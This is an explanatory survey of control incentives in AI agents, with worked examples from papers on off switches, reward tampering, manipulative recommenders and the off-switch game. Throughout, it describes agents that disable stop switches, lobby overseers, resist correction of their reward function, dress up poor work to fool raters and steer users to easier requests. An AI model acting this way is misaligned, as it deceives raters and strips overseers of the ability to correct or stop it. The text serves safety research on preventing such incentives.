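Researchers have proposed penalising an agent for changing a sensitive variable, using a penalty they call an *impact measure*. The agent then maximises U − λδ, where U is its original utility, δ is the impact measure and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Carey notes that the optimal policy has the least impact of any policy that reaches the same utility, because a policy with the same utility and less impact would score higher.

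If alerts only reduce attention, small steps score 10 − 0.5λ and large steps score 9, so the agent switches to large steps once λ is above 2. But the penalty also creates an instrumental control incentive on the overseer's attention, because attention now affects the objective. With λ = 3, the agent takes large steps and gets 9. If it took large steps but the overseer's attention were at the level that small steps would produce, it would get 7.5.

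That incentive can be useful or worrying, depending on the baseline. If the designers compare the overseer's attention with what it would have been after large steps on the same day, tiredness from other causes affects both sides of the comparison, so the agent gains nothing by correcting it. If the designers set a fixed target, the agent gains by counteracting any change in attention, whatever caused it. Carey gives the example of a recommender that suppresses political content from outside creators to keep users' views where they were. An agent with a fixed target for its overseer's attention would likewise have a reason to manage the overseer.

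### Whether the agent meant to do it

The overseer in the example might ask whether the agent intended to wear them down. Several researchers have defined intention formally, each in terms of a hypothetical change to the agent's situation.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, remove variables from an influence diagram and check whether the optimal policy changes. The agent intended the smallest set of variables whose removal changes the policy. They test this on the trolley problem, in which someone can throw a switch to divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track where it will kill one man. The agent would still throw the switch if the man weren't there, so his death is a side effect. In another version, the side track loops back to the main track and the trolley stops only if it hits the man. The agent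 then intends to hit him, because diverting the trolley would be pointless without the collision, but doesn't intend to kill him.

The control test gives a different result for the original side track. The agent gains 5 utility if the five people survive and loses 1 if the man dies. If the agent threw the switch but the trolley missed the man, as it would have if the agent had done nothing, the agent's utility would be 5 instead of 4. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on whether the trolley hits him, even though it would rather not hit him.

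In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) fix some variables at the values they take under the agent's actual choice. If some alternative then becomes at least as good as that choice, and fixing a smaller set of variables would not have this effect, the agent intended to affect those variables. The analyst must choose a *reference set* of alternatives, and the result can depend on which ones are included. In their example, a philanthropist gains one unit of utility for each school or clinic supported and loses one unit for running any programme.

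| Option | Schools | Clinics | Utility | With 5 schools guaranteed | With 4 clinics guaranteed | With both guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 (chosen) | 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If the reference set includes Programme 2, guaranteeing the schools is enough to make the philanthropist switch, so the definition implies that the philanthropist intended to affect only the schools. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider this wrong and use doing nothing as the only alternative. Doing nothing is then as good as the chosen programme only if both the schools and the clinics are guaranteed, so the definition implies that the philanthropist intended to affect both. The control test needs no reference set and finds an incentive on the clinics, because Programme 1 with the five clinics of Programme 2 would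 yield 9 instead of 8.

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up taking. A surgeon who performs a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the death if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) therefore also define an intention to bring about a particular outcome, which must be the best that the chosen action could produce. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where this definition goes wrong. A recommender earns reward while a user watches, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. Sleep is the best outcome for the recommender, so by the 2018 definition it intends the user to watch only when they are asleep, even though it can't cause them to sleep.

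In Ward and colleagues' own definition, the outcome is guaranteed only in particular cases, and both the set of variables and the set of cases must be as small as possible. In the switch example with a tampering cost of 1, the agent intentionally keeps the signal off in the 40 per cent of cases in which the overseer wants a stop. In the other 60 per cent, the signal would have stayed off anyway, so the agent does not intentionally keep it off.

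The definition of intention distinguishes side effects from means. A man who burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy a neighbour's car, intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. A robot that resists shutdown so that it can fetch coffee does intend to stay on, because it would not need to resist if staying on were guaranteed.

Ward and colleagues prove that their definition of intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive, but the two can differ in a particular model. When hurrying would also avoid a stop, and would reduce the agent's utility by as much as disabling the switch, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the signal. But if it disables the switch rather than leaving it alone, it still does so to keep the signal off. Intention is therefore more informative here for judging what an agent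 did.

Intent and the instrumental control incentive also differ in the earlier example of two redundant stop signals, which the agent disables with one action. By the definitions of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and of Ward and colleagues, the agent intends to keep each signal off, because guaranteeing that either one stays off would make tampering unnecessary. Carey calls this *additive* intent and also defines *subtractive* intent, which an agent has toward a variable if its policy would do no better than an alternative without its influence on that variable. Like the instrumental control incentive, subtractive intent applies to the pair of signals but not to either one alone.

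None of these definitions implies that the agent with the alerts intended to wear down its overseer. The agent would still take small steps if the overseer were certain to be inattentive, because small steps earn it more. Checking only for intention would therefore miss the damage, as the control test does.

### Incentives that survive through a proxy

Armstrong didn't think the reply went far enough. He wrote that when two variables carry much of the same information, the agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the protected one. In the mace example, the system uses the newcomer's skill as a proxy for their ranking, and the proxy is accurate in every case the system has seen.

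More data may not solve the problem. Armstrong and Gorman point out that newcomers who learn the mace but don't come to rank it higher would be rare and probably unlike other newcomers. One might be an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. A system that relied on such cases would choose every newcomer's opponents based on the behavior of a few atypical players. They also argue that manipulative actions will usually stay correlated with high predicted income after the redesign, though perhaps less strongly.

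The same thing can happen with an off switch even if the agent's model is correct. In the earlier example, arguing with the overseer reduced the agent's score by 1 and lowered the probability that the overseer wanted a stop from 0.4 to 0.1. Suppose the designers change the objective so that it ignores any change in the overseer's wish. Arguing now scores 5 and leaving the switch alone scores 6, so the agent stops arguing. But suppose arguing also makes the overseer trust the agent more, and a trusted agent receives extra tools worth 2 on average. Arguing then scores 7, so the agent argues, and the probability that the overseer wants a stop falls to 0.1, as it did before the redesign.

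The control test correctly finds no incentive on the overseer's wish in the redesigned diagram. It flags the overseer's trust, through the path D → T → U, only if the analyst has drawn T. If a single arrow from D to U includes the effect of trust, the test misses it. Armstrong and Gorman exposed the proxy in their game by splitting such an arrow to show the newcomer's skill. The impact test flags the overseer's wish in either diagram, because both the wish and the utility are downstream of the decision.

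## Worked cases of requests, ratings, editable reward functions and deference

Besides using an off switch, overseers can control an agent by making requests, rating its finished work, writing its reward function and deciding whether it may carry out a plan. The numbers in the four cases are illustrative unless credited to a published paper.

### Requests the user would not have made

Suppose an assistant receives a reward of 1 when it completes a user's request and 0 otherwise. It completes 90 per cent of easy requests and 40 per cent of hard ones, and half of its users have a hard request in mind. Before they ask, the assistant can steer them towards something simpler. Steering subtracts 0.05 from its reward and raises the share of easy requests from 0.5 to 0.9.

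The diagram has four nodes: the user's original need N, the assistant's decision D, the request R and the utility U. Its arrows are N → R, D → R, R → U and D → U. The need and the request each have a directed path to the utility, so both can have positive value of control. Only the request lies on a directed path from the decision to the utility, so by the control test the assistant may have a control incentive on the request but not on the need.

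The payoffs are:

- leave the user alone: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65
- steer: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.80
- steer, but with the requests users would have made anyway: 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60

Steering is the only optimal decision, and 0.60 differs from 0.80, so the assistant has an instrumental control incentive on the request. If it could choose every request outright, it would always choose an easy one and earn 0.90, so full control of the request would add another 0.10.

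Steering can harm users even though it raises the completion rate from 65 to 85 per cent. If steering only ever turns hard requests into easy ones, the assistant solves a hard problem for only 4 per cent of all users, down from 20 per cent without steering. The diagram can't show this until the analyst adds a node for whether the assistant met the original need. The test also flags helpful questions that turn a vague request into a clear one, because they work through the same path as manipulation, D → R → U.

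An assistant that reads a draft of the request before it decides will steer only the users with hard drafts, who need the most help. For a hard draft, steering yields 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.75, against 0.40 for leaving the draft alone. Steering gains nothing for an easy draft. The average rises to 0.825.

The incentive to steer comes from the gap between the success rates on easy and hard requests. Steering moves 40 per cent of requests from hard to easy, so it gains 0.4 times the gap, which is 0.20 here. If training raised the success rate on hard requests to 80 per cent, the gain would shrink to 0.04. That is less than steering subtracts from the payoff, so an optimal assistant would stop steering. The incentive would remain, because the steered requests would raise the payoff from 0.85 to 0.89 if steering subtracted nothing. The assistant would steer again if it had a way to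 do so that subtracted less than 0.04.

The recommender system that Everitt and colleagues analyse has the same structure, with the user's influenced opinions in place of the request. They connect it to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's hypothesis that an advanced system would manipulate its objective function or its human overseer to obtain reward. In their terms, such a system would have an instrumental control incentive on the function or the overseer's behaviour.

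### Work that looks better than it is

Suppose the agent's reward is a rating, which is 1 if its work impresses the rater and 0 otherwise. The agent can do honest work or dress up poor work. Honest work turns out good 75 per cent of the time. Good honest work impresses the rater 80 per cent of the time and poor honest work 40 per cent, so honest work impresses the rater 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 70 per cent of the time overall. Dressed-up work impresses the rater 90 per cent of the time, whatever its quality.

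The decision D affects the quality Q and, through the presentation, the impression I. Quality also affects the impression, which determines the rating U, the agent's utility. The arrows are therefore D → Q, D → I, Q → I and I → U. Quality and impression both lie on a directed path from D to U, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on each.

In this model the agent has an incentive to control the rater's impression but not the quality of the work. It earns 0.9 by dressing up poor work. If the rater's impression were what honest work would have produced, the agent would earn only 0.7. If the quality were what honest work would have produced and the agent dressed the work up anyway, it would still earn 0.9. Control of quality has no value to the agent either, since honest work of guaranteed quality would impress the rater only 80 per cent of the time.

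The rater in this example gives good honest work higher ratings than poor honest work, so an analyst who studied only honest agents would find that ratings rise with quality. But the definition applies to optimal policies, and an optimal agent does a kind of work whose ratings aren't linked to its quality.

Suppose the rater closely inspects a random share of the work. Inspection always exposes dressed-up poor work, which then earns 0, and doesn't change any other rating.

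| Share inspected | Honest work | Dressed-up poor work | Optimal decision | Payoff with the other option's quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Dress up | 0.90 (no incentive on quality) |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.81 | Dress up | 0.88 (incentive on quality) |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.63 | Honest work | 0.40 (incentive on quality) |

When the rater inspects 10 per cent of the work, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on quality but still hands in poor work. It would earn slightly more if the work behind the presentation were better, but not enough to make honest work worthwhile. Honest work becomes worthwhile only when the rater inspects more than two-ninths of the work, about 22 per cent.

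The worry about ratings has some theoretical support. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Lang and others, who showed that when people see only part of what an AI system does, training from human feedback can lead the system to present work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, draw a closely related diagram. Their reward function takes as input an observation of the world rather than its true state, and a separate node describes how the observation relates to the features that matter for the task. The agent's action can change that node, which creates a path from the action through the node and the observation to the reward. They call this tampering with the reward function's input.

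Their example is a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function counts the diamonds in the goal area that are within its view, which covers only four tiles near the agent. The agent can step on a special tile to add a fake diamond to this view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. It earns the most reward by filling all four tiles with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

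In that example the agent shares its camera with the reward function, so anything it does to fool the reward function also spoils its own view. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that this restrains the agent somewhat, because it may need accurate information to act well. An agent that makes its work look better than it is to a rater has no such restraint, because it misleads only the rater and still knows how good the work is.

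They separate input tampering from ordinary gaming, in which the agent exploits a reward function that overvalues some states. If raters prefer long answers, an agent that writes long answers is gaming their standard. It tampers with the input when it changes the relationship between quality and appearance beyond the range its designers intended, and the arrows in the diagram can't show where that range ends.

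### A reward function the agent can edit

The agent could influence the rater's evidence but not the rater's judgement. An agent with write access to its own reward function can change the judgement itself.

Suppose the reward function gives 1 for each diamond the agent delivers and subtracts 1 for each rock. The agent has time to deliver either two diamonds or five rocks. It can also rewrite the function to give 1 for each rock and subtract 1 for each diamond.

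| Delivery | Original function | Rewritten function |
|---|---|---|
| Two diamonds | 2 | −2 |
| Five rocks | −5 | 5 |

One decision D covers both choices. D affects the function F and the delivery S, which both affect the utility U, so both tests flag F and S. The designers want an incentive on S, because the agent should earn its reward by delivering diamonds. The problem is the incentive on F, which comes from the path D → F → U.

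The optimal agent rewrites the reward function, delivers five rocks and gets a reward of 5. If it had left the function alone and delivered two diamonds, it would have got 2. Changing only the function back to its original form would give the five rocks a reward of −5. Changing only the delivery back to two diamonds would give −2 under the new function. Both rewards differ from 5, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on both the function and the delivery.

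Rewriting the function and switching to rocks together gain the agent 3, but undoing only the rewrite leaves it 10 worse off, and undoing only the switch leaves it 7 worse off. These losses don't add up to the joint gain because each change benefits the agent only when combined with the other. An analyst therefore can't use such figures to divide the blame for tampering between the function and the delivery.

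More control of the function would have no value to the agent, since no combination in the table yields more than 5. The same is true of more control over an off switch that the agent can disable without penalty.

The reward-tampering paper models the same problem over several time steps. Each step has a state, an action, a reward and a node for the current reward function. Another node represents the reward function the designers intend, which the agent can't alter. The next reward function depends on the current one, the intended one, the state and the agent's action, so the diagram includes both corrections by the user and interference by the agent. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues worry about the path from the first action through the second reward function to the second reward. They want the agent to earn the reward through the state instead.

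They illustrate it with a second version of their grid, in which two tiles hold the rewards for rocks and for diamonds. When the agent stands on one of these tiles, the value there flips between −1 and +1. The reward function is wrong at first because it rewards rocks, but the user corrects it if the agent walks over the user's tile. A standard optimal agent sets both values to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

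This agent could also tamper without editing anything, by avoiding the user. Suppose the function that rewards rocks was the original, installed by mistake, and passing the user would correct it. With the numbers in the table, an agent that avoids the user delivers five rocks and gets 5, while one that accepts the correction delivers two diamonds and gets 2. These payoffs are the same as before. The paper treats both avoiding a correction and hacking the function as tampering with the reward function because they have the same structure.

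Whether behaviour counts as tampering depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. The two reward tiles in the grid are part of the environment, like any other tiles. If the analyst included them in the state, the diagram would be D → S → U. The test would then flag the state, as the designers expect, and the same behaviour would look like normal work. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore say that one can't identify tampering without specifying which part of the environment is the reward function and under what conditions it should match the intended one.

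Another of their diagrams shows an agent that scores the future by its current reward function but expects its later actions to follow whatever function is in force then. Its first action affects the next function, which affects its next action, which affects a state that the current function scores. If the agent has the diamond function, it would not install the rock function, because its later self would then deliver five rocks, which it scores at −5. But if it has the rock function by mistake, it avoids the user, because after a correction it would deliver two diamonds, which it scores at −2. The agent protects its current function whether or not that function is the right one, so an overseer who made a mistake at the start would find it hard to correct.

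### Deferring to a human who can say no

The first three cases gave the agent a reason to weaken the overseer's control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with a reason to preserve that control. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

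Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The human knows which value is correct, but the robot doesn't. Acting at once gives an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off gives 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. This is 4 more than acting at once, because the human prevents an average loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4.

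Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that a free observation never hurts a rational decision-maker, because the human's answer tells the robot whether the action is good.

In the diagram, V is the action's value to the human, D is the robot's decision, H is the human's answer and U is the common payoff. The arrows are V → H, V → U, D → H, D → U and H → U. The human answers only if the robot asks. If the robot asks and gets no answer, it stays idle and gets 0.

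The control test flags the human's answer because D → H → U is a directed path. The robot does have an instrumental control incentive on that answer, since it gets 6 by waiting but would get 0 if it waited and the human gave no answer, as happens under "act". The agent in the switch example has the same kind of incentive on the stop signal. The test doesn't distinguish the two cases, although this robot uses its influence to bring the human into the decision.

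The value of control is more informative here. If the human is perfectly informed, control of the answer is worth nothing to the robot, because the human already gives the answer the robot would choose. If the human errs with probability e, whichever answer is right, waiting yields 10 × (0.6 − e). At e = 0.1 the robot still defers and gets 5, but control of the answer is now worth 1.

### When the robot stops asking

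With probability p that the action is good, waiting yields 10(p − e) and acting yields 20p − 10. The robot therefore prefers waiting to acting only if the human's error rate e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the human errs less often than the robot would by acting. A robot that is 60 per cent sure the action is good defers to a human who errs in fewer than 40 per cent of cases, while one that is 95 per cent sure defers only if the human errs in fewer than 5 per cent.

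Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. A robot that is certain of its action's value will let a human decide whether to switch it off only if that human is perfectly rational.

They also work out the case where the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is then

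Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how fast that probability rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to the action's value. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random.

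The robot's incentive to wait depends on that sensitivity. If the human stopped the robot at random half the time, the expected payoff would be 1 for waiting and 2 for acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that treats the human as a random part of its environment never does better by waiting than by taking the better of its other two options.

This diagram doesn't reveal the robot's incentive to evade the human. When the robot acts without asking, it gets 2, and it would still get 2 if the human's answer were set to whatever it would have been had the robot asked. In this diagram, the robot that defers therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the human's decision, while the robot that evades the human has none. To detect the evasion, the analyst has to draw the stop as a separate node, as in the switch example. A stop that took effect half the time would cut the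 acting robot's payoff from 2 to 1, and the analysis would then show an incentive to prevent it.

Other features of the game also matter. One, noted by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is that the human's answer is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could disable its switch and run a test that is right 95 per cent of the time, it would get 5.5, more than the 5 it gets from a human who is right 90 per cent of the time.

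Garber and colleagues report that Freedman and Gleave showed that the main results also require asking to carry no penalty. In the example, if asking reduced the payoff by 1, the robot that is 60 per cent sure would still ask, since it gains 4 from a perfect human's answer. The robot that is 95 per cent sure gains only 0.5, so it would act without asking.

Later papers relaxed the assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief and any pattern of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this analysis unrealistically models an irrational human as trying to minimise their own utility, and that its robot never learns what the human prefers. In their version,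 the human first states preferences between options and the robot learns from them. A rational human keeps control, as in the original. With a human of limited rationality, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the human wants, which a model that outputs a single best estimate does not do.

Forced choices are a less obvious source of apparent error. People who label data often have to pick the better of two answers even when they can't rank them, and they may choose differently the next time, which looks irrational to the robot. If a human picks at random in a fifth of cases, the robot may infer an error rate of 10 per cent, and a robot that is 95 per cent sure would then stop asking.

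### When both sides know something

In the off-switch game, only the human has private information. In Garber and colleagues' version, each side sees something the other doesn't, so a robot that shares the human's goals may bypass the human even when the human is perfectly rational.

Their main example concerns deleting files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system. The robot knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code yields a payoff of 0.

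| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Running the code yields −1 on average on version 1.0 and 2 on version 2.0, so the human says no on the first and yes on the second, and the pair averages 1. They do better if the robot asks only about modern code and runs legacy code, which is half of all cases, without asking. The human still says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the only optimal arrangement.

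The robot asks only about modern code, so a question tells the human that the code is modern, and silence is informative too. If the robot instead asked only about legacy code, the human's best answers would be reversed, yes on 1.0 and no on 2.0. Because the human's rule depends on the robot's policy, the single-agent tests can mislead here.

If the human knows everything the robot knows, the robot can always defer without loss, and if the robot knows everything the human knows, it never needs to. Garber and colleagues prove that, between these extremes, the robot may defer less when the human knows more. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the optimal robot asks every time. If the human sees the full number, the optimal robot runs one of its two kinds of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from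 1 to 4/3.

Communication has similar effects. If the robot can tell the human everything it has observed, there is an optimal arrangement in which it always defers. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing one more can change it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

These results assume that both sides coordinate perfectly. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who ignores what the robot's question reveals, and most of the results still hold. But giving such a human more information can now lower the joint payoff, so the robot could gain by showing the human less, even though it shares the human's goals completely. In a diagram with a node O for what the human sees, this incentive follows the path D → O → H → U, so the control test would flag the human's information as well as their answer.

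*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from a version of this game and argues that a small set of utilities is enough to guarantee that the robot accepts correction. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), this guarantee does not rely on the robot's uncertainty about what the human wants. *The Oversight Game* studies when to use limited human oversight. In the simple game, a perfect human's answer is worth 4 to the robot that is 60 per cent sure and 0.5 to the one that is 95 per cent sure, which suggests that a human with time for one question should answer the first robot. This works only if the second robot has good reason for its confidence.

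## Changing the design to remove the incentive

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if a directed path runs from its decision through that variable to its utility. Designers can remove the incentive by cutting the path before or after the variable. They can also keep the path and set the payoffs so that the agent gains nothing by using it.

### Cutting the path from the decision to the variable

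In the running example with a tampering cost of 1, the agent disables the switch and gets 9. Suppose engineers make the switch tamper-proof, which removes the arrow D → B. The agent can still lobby the overseer, which costs it 2 and lowers the probability that the overseer wants a stop from 0.4 to 0.1. Its options are now:

- leave the overseer alone: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- lobby: 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

The optimal agent lobbies, because it gains by changing the overseer's wish. It could have lobbied before the engineers secured the switch, but disabling the switch gave it more utility, so tests of the old system would not have revealed the lobbying. The stop signal is still on a directed path, D → W → B → U, so the test still flags it.

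This can happen even if the switch isn't perfectly secure. If an attempt to disable it works with probability q, the attempt yields 5 + 4q on average, which beats lobbying only if q is above 0.5. So if engineers can block slightly more than half of all attempts, the agent will lobby instead of tampering.

To remove the arrow D → W as well, designers could have the overseer decide before reading anything the agent has written. But this would also block honest warnings, such as that stopping now would leave a database half-written. Designers could instead subtract more from the agent's payoff when it lobbies. Lobbying raises the agent's expected payoff by 3 before the deduction, so a deduction of 3.5 would stop it from lobbying. The agent would still have the incentive, though, and would act on it if it found a way to influence the overseer with a deduction below 3.

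### Cutting the path from the variable to the utility

Sometimes the agent can't do its job without influencing the variable. The recommender system that Everitt and colleagues analyse has to choose what users see, which can change their opinions. The redesign that Armstrong and Gorman criticised cuts the path from those opinions to the utility by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. The system still has an instrumental control incentive on the predicted clicks, so it looks for posts the user would like.

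This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click, ignoring any effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions. Suppose the system shows two posts per session. Users click on a calm post half the time. They click on a first outrage post 40 per cent of the time, but it provokes them enough that they click on a second one 90 per cent of the time. The table shows the actual clicks per session and the clicks two different models would predict.

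| Posts shown | Actual clicks | Model trained on posts shown alone | Model trained on whole sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two calm posts | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two outrage posts | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

A model trained on whole sessions learns that users click on 65 per cent of outrage posts on average. That average already includes the effect of provoking users, so the system keeps provoking them even though its diagram has no path through their opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own.

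With that model, the system shows calm posts and loses the 0.3 clicks per session it used to gain by changing the user. It also gets no credit for changes that users would welcome. For example, a language course might start with an easy lesson because it makes the harder one more appealing, but a model of the original student would ignore that benefit. The path can also return if the developers later retrain the model on people whose opinions the system has already changed, because its posts then influence its predictions.

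Designers could treat the off switch in the same way, by scoring the agent as if the stop signal had behaved as it does when the agent leaves the switch alone. Leaving the switch alone would then score 6 and disabling it 5, so the agent would leave it alone. This is a path-specific objective, which leaves out the agent's influence along a chosen path. Everitt and colleagues' overview lists it with current-reward-function optimisation, which cuts the path through a reward function that the agent can edit. Both are difficult because someone has to calculate a score for events that didn't happen. Proxies for the protected variable can also bring the behaviour back.

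*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies a related idea to agents that learn from a supervisor's feedback. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and learns from the supervisor's rating of the other. Tampering that shifts all ratings by the same amount doesn't change their order, so training doesn't reinforce it. The guarantee doesn't cover tampering that favours particular actions.

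### Keeping the path and equalising the payoffs

Designers can leave both parts of the path in place and give the agent the same reward for being stopped as for finishing. In the running example, a reward of 10 for being stopped removes the agent's incentive to control the signal. The table compares three rewards for being stopped, assuming that disabling the switch and setting off the signal each reduce the agent's reward by 1. The last column shows how much better off the agent is with a working switch than with a broken one that never stops it.

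| Payment on a stop | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Set off the signal | Value of a working switch to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | −1 | −4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 9 | 11 | 0.8 |

An agent that gets a reward of 10 when stopped will give up no reward to maintain the switch. If a cable comes loose, the agent won't reconnect it even if doing so would reduce its reward by only 0.01. An agent that gets 12 when stopped would give up as much as 0.8 to repair the switch, but it does best by setting off the stop signal itself. It could get the same result by working so badly that the overseer always wanted to stop it.

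It is hard to encourage repairs without also encouraging unwanted stops. If the overseer wants a stop with probability p and the agent's reward for being stopped is s, a working switch is worth p × (s − 10) to the agent, and causing a stop in the remaining cases is worth another (1 − p) × (s − 10). If the overseer wants a stop less than half the time, any reward that encourages repairs gives the agent a stronger reason to cause unwanted stops. Designers could safely use a reward above 10 only if repairing the switch took the agent little effort and setting it off took a lot.

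The payment also has to follow the value of the task. If the agent is working on something worth 3, a fixed payment of 10 gives it a strong reason to be stopped. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, solve this with a corrective reward. When an agent changes from a reward R to a reward R′, it receives a one-off amount:

C = (what it could expect to earn if R continued) − (what it expects to earn under R′)

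After the change, the agent's expected total is the same as if R had continued, so the agent has no reason to hasten or delay the change. The designers don't need to understand R, because the numbers come from the agent's own estimates.

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the method with a robot at a concert that gives wristbands at the door to people old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of those attending are old enough, and people look the right age two-thirds of the time. The robot loses 1 if it asks for identification. A human checks one person in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if the human finds that it got a wristband wrong. At the bar, the robot earns 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

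The robot earns 0.99 per person on average if it gives everyone a wristband, against about 0.50 if it judges age by looks. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a corrective reward between the two jobs that cancels whatever the robot expects to earn at the bar, so only the human checks matter at the door. Giving everyone a wristband then loses 1/200 on average and judging by looks loses 1/300, so the robot judges by looks. The correction removes the reason to cheat, but the robot still never asks for identification, and a third of the people it gives wristbands to are too young.

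Indifference has other drawbacks. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that if an agent can't affect the probability of an event and gets a constant reward whenever it happens, the agent behaves as if the event were impossible. An agent with a secure switch and a fixed reward for being stopped therefore has no reason to save its work in case someone stops it. The corrective reward is also unstable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of R′, so that the agent would lose something by deleting the corrective reward. But if the agent expects to earn anything under R′, it then slightly prefers the change, like the agent that gets a little more than 10 for being stopped.

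### Why the balance is hard to keep

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents that can leave a shutdown button alone, or try to prevent or cause a press. The first, described earlier, is that under six conditions an agent with a preference about the button acts on that preference.

An agent with no preference would have no reason to interfere, but the second theorem shows that a useful agent would rarely be in that position. It assumes that the agent can compare any two prospects, that its preferences are transitive, and that they don't depend on what other options are available. If such an agent has no preference between two prospects, it must be indifferent, so any improvement to either one creates a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers 0 to 5 facts in a short or long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length.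 There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most 6. In the switch example, an agent that is indifferent between being stopped and finishing a task worth 10 would rather finish a task worth 11 than be stopped.

The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence the shutdown button. Let ⟨6, 6⟩ be a payoff of 6 now and 6 later, and ⟨6, shutdown⟩ be 6 now followed by a shutdown. If an agent is indifferent between these two, and is patient enough to prefer ⟨5, 8⟩ to ⟨6, 6⟩, it must also prefer ⟨5, 8⟩ to ⟨6, shutdown⟩. It would therefore give up 1 now if that prevented the shutdown and let it get 8 later. However, patience is also part of what makes an agent useful.

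These results don't apply to a corrective reward that varies with the situation. Such a reward breaks one of their conditions, because how the agent ranks being stopped against a given task then depends on what else it could have done. Thornley sees some promise in this but notes that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents fail. Thornley is exploring a different exception, in which the agent has no preference between a short run and a long one, even after one of them improves.

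Carissa Cullen and colleagues have built on that idea by training agents to choose at random between shorter and longer games. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad argues that such agents give up a lot of reward. If the short game offers one coin and the long game ten, an agent that picks each half the time collects 5.5 on average, while one that always picks the long game collects 10. The gap grows with the number of coins in the long game. Cullen and colleagues are aware of this loss.

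### What the theorems show about catastrophic risk

Thorstad also questions whether Thornley's theorems support the claim that people would be unable to shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe. He accepts the mathematics but objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A dog that prefers to eat something it has found may still prefer to drop it when its owner tells it to.

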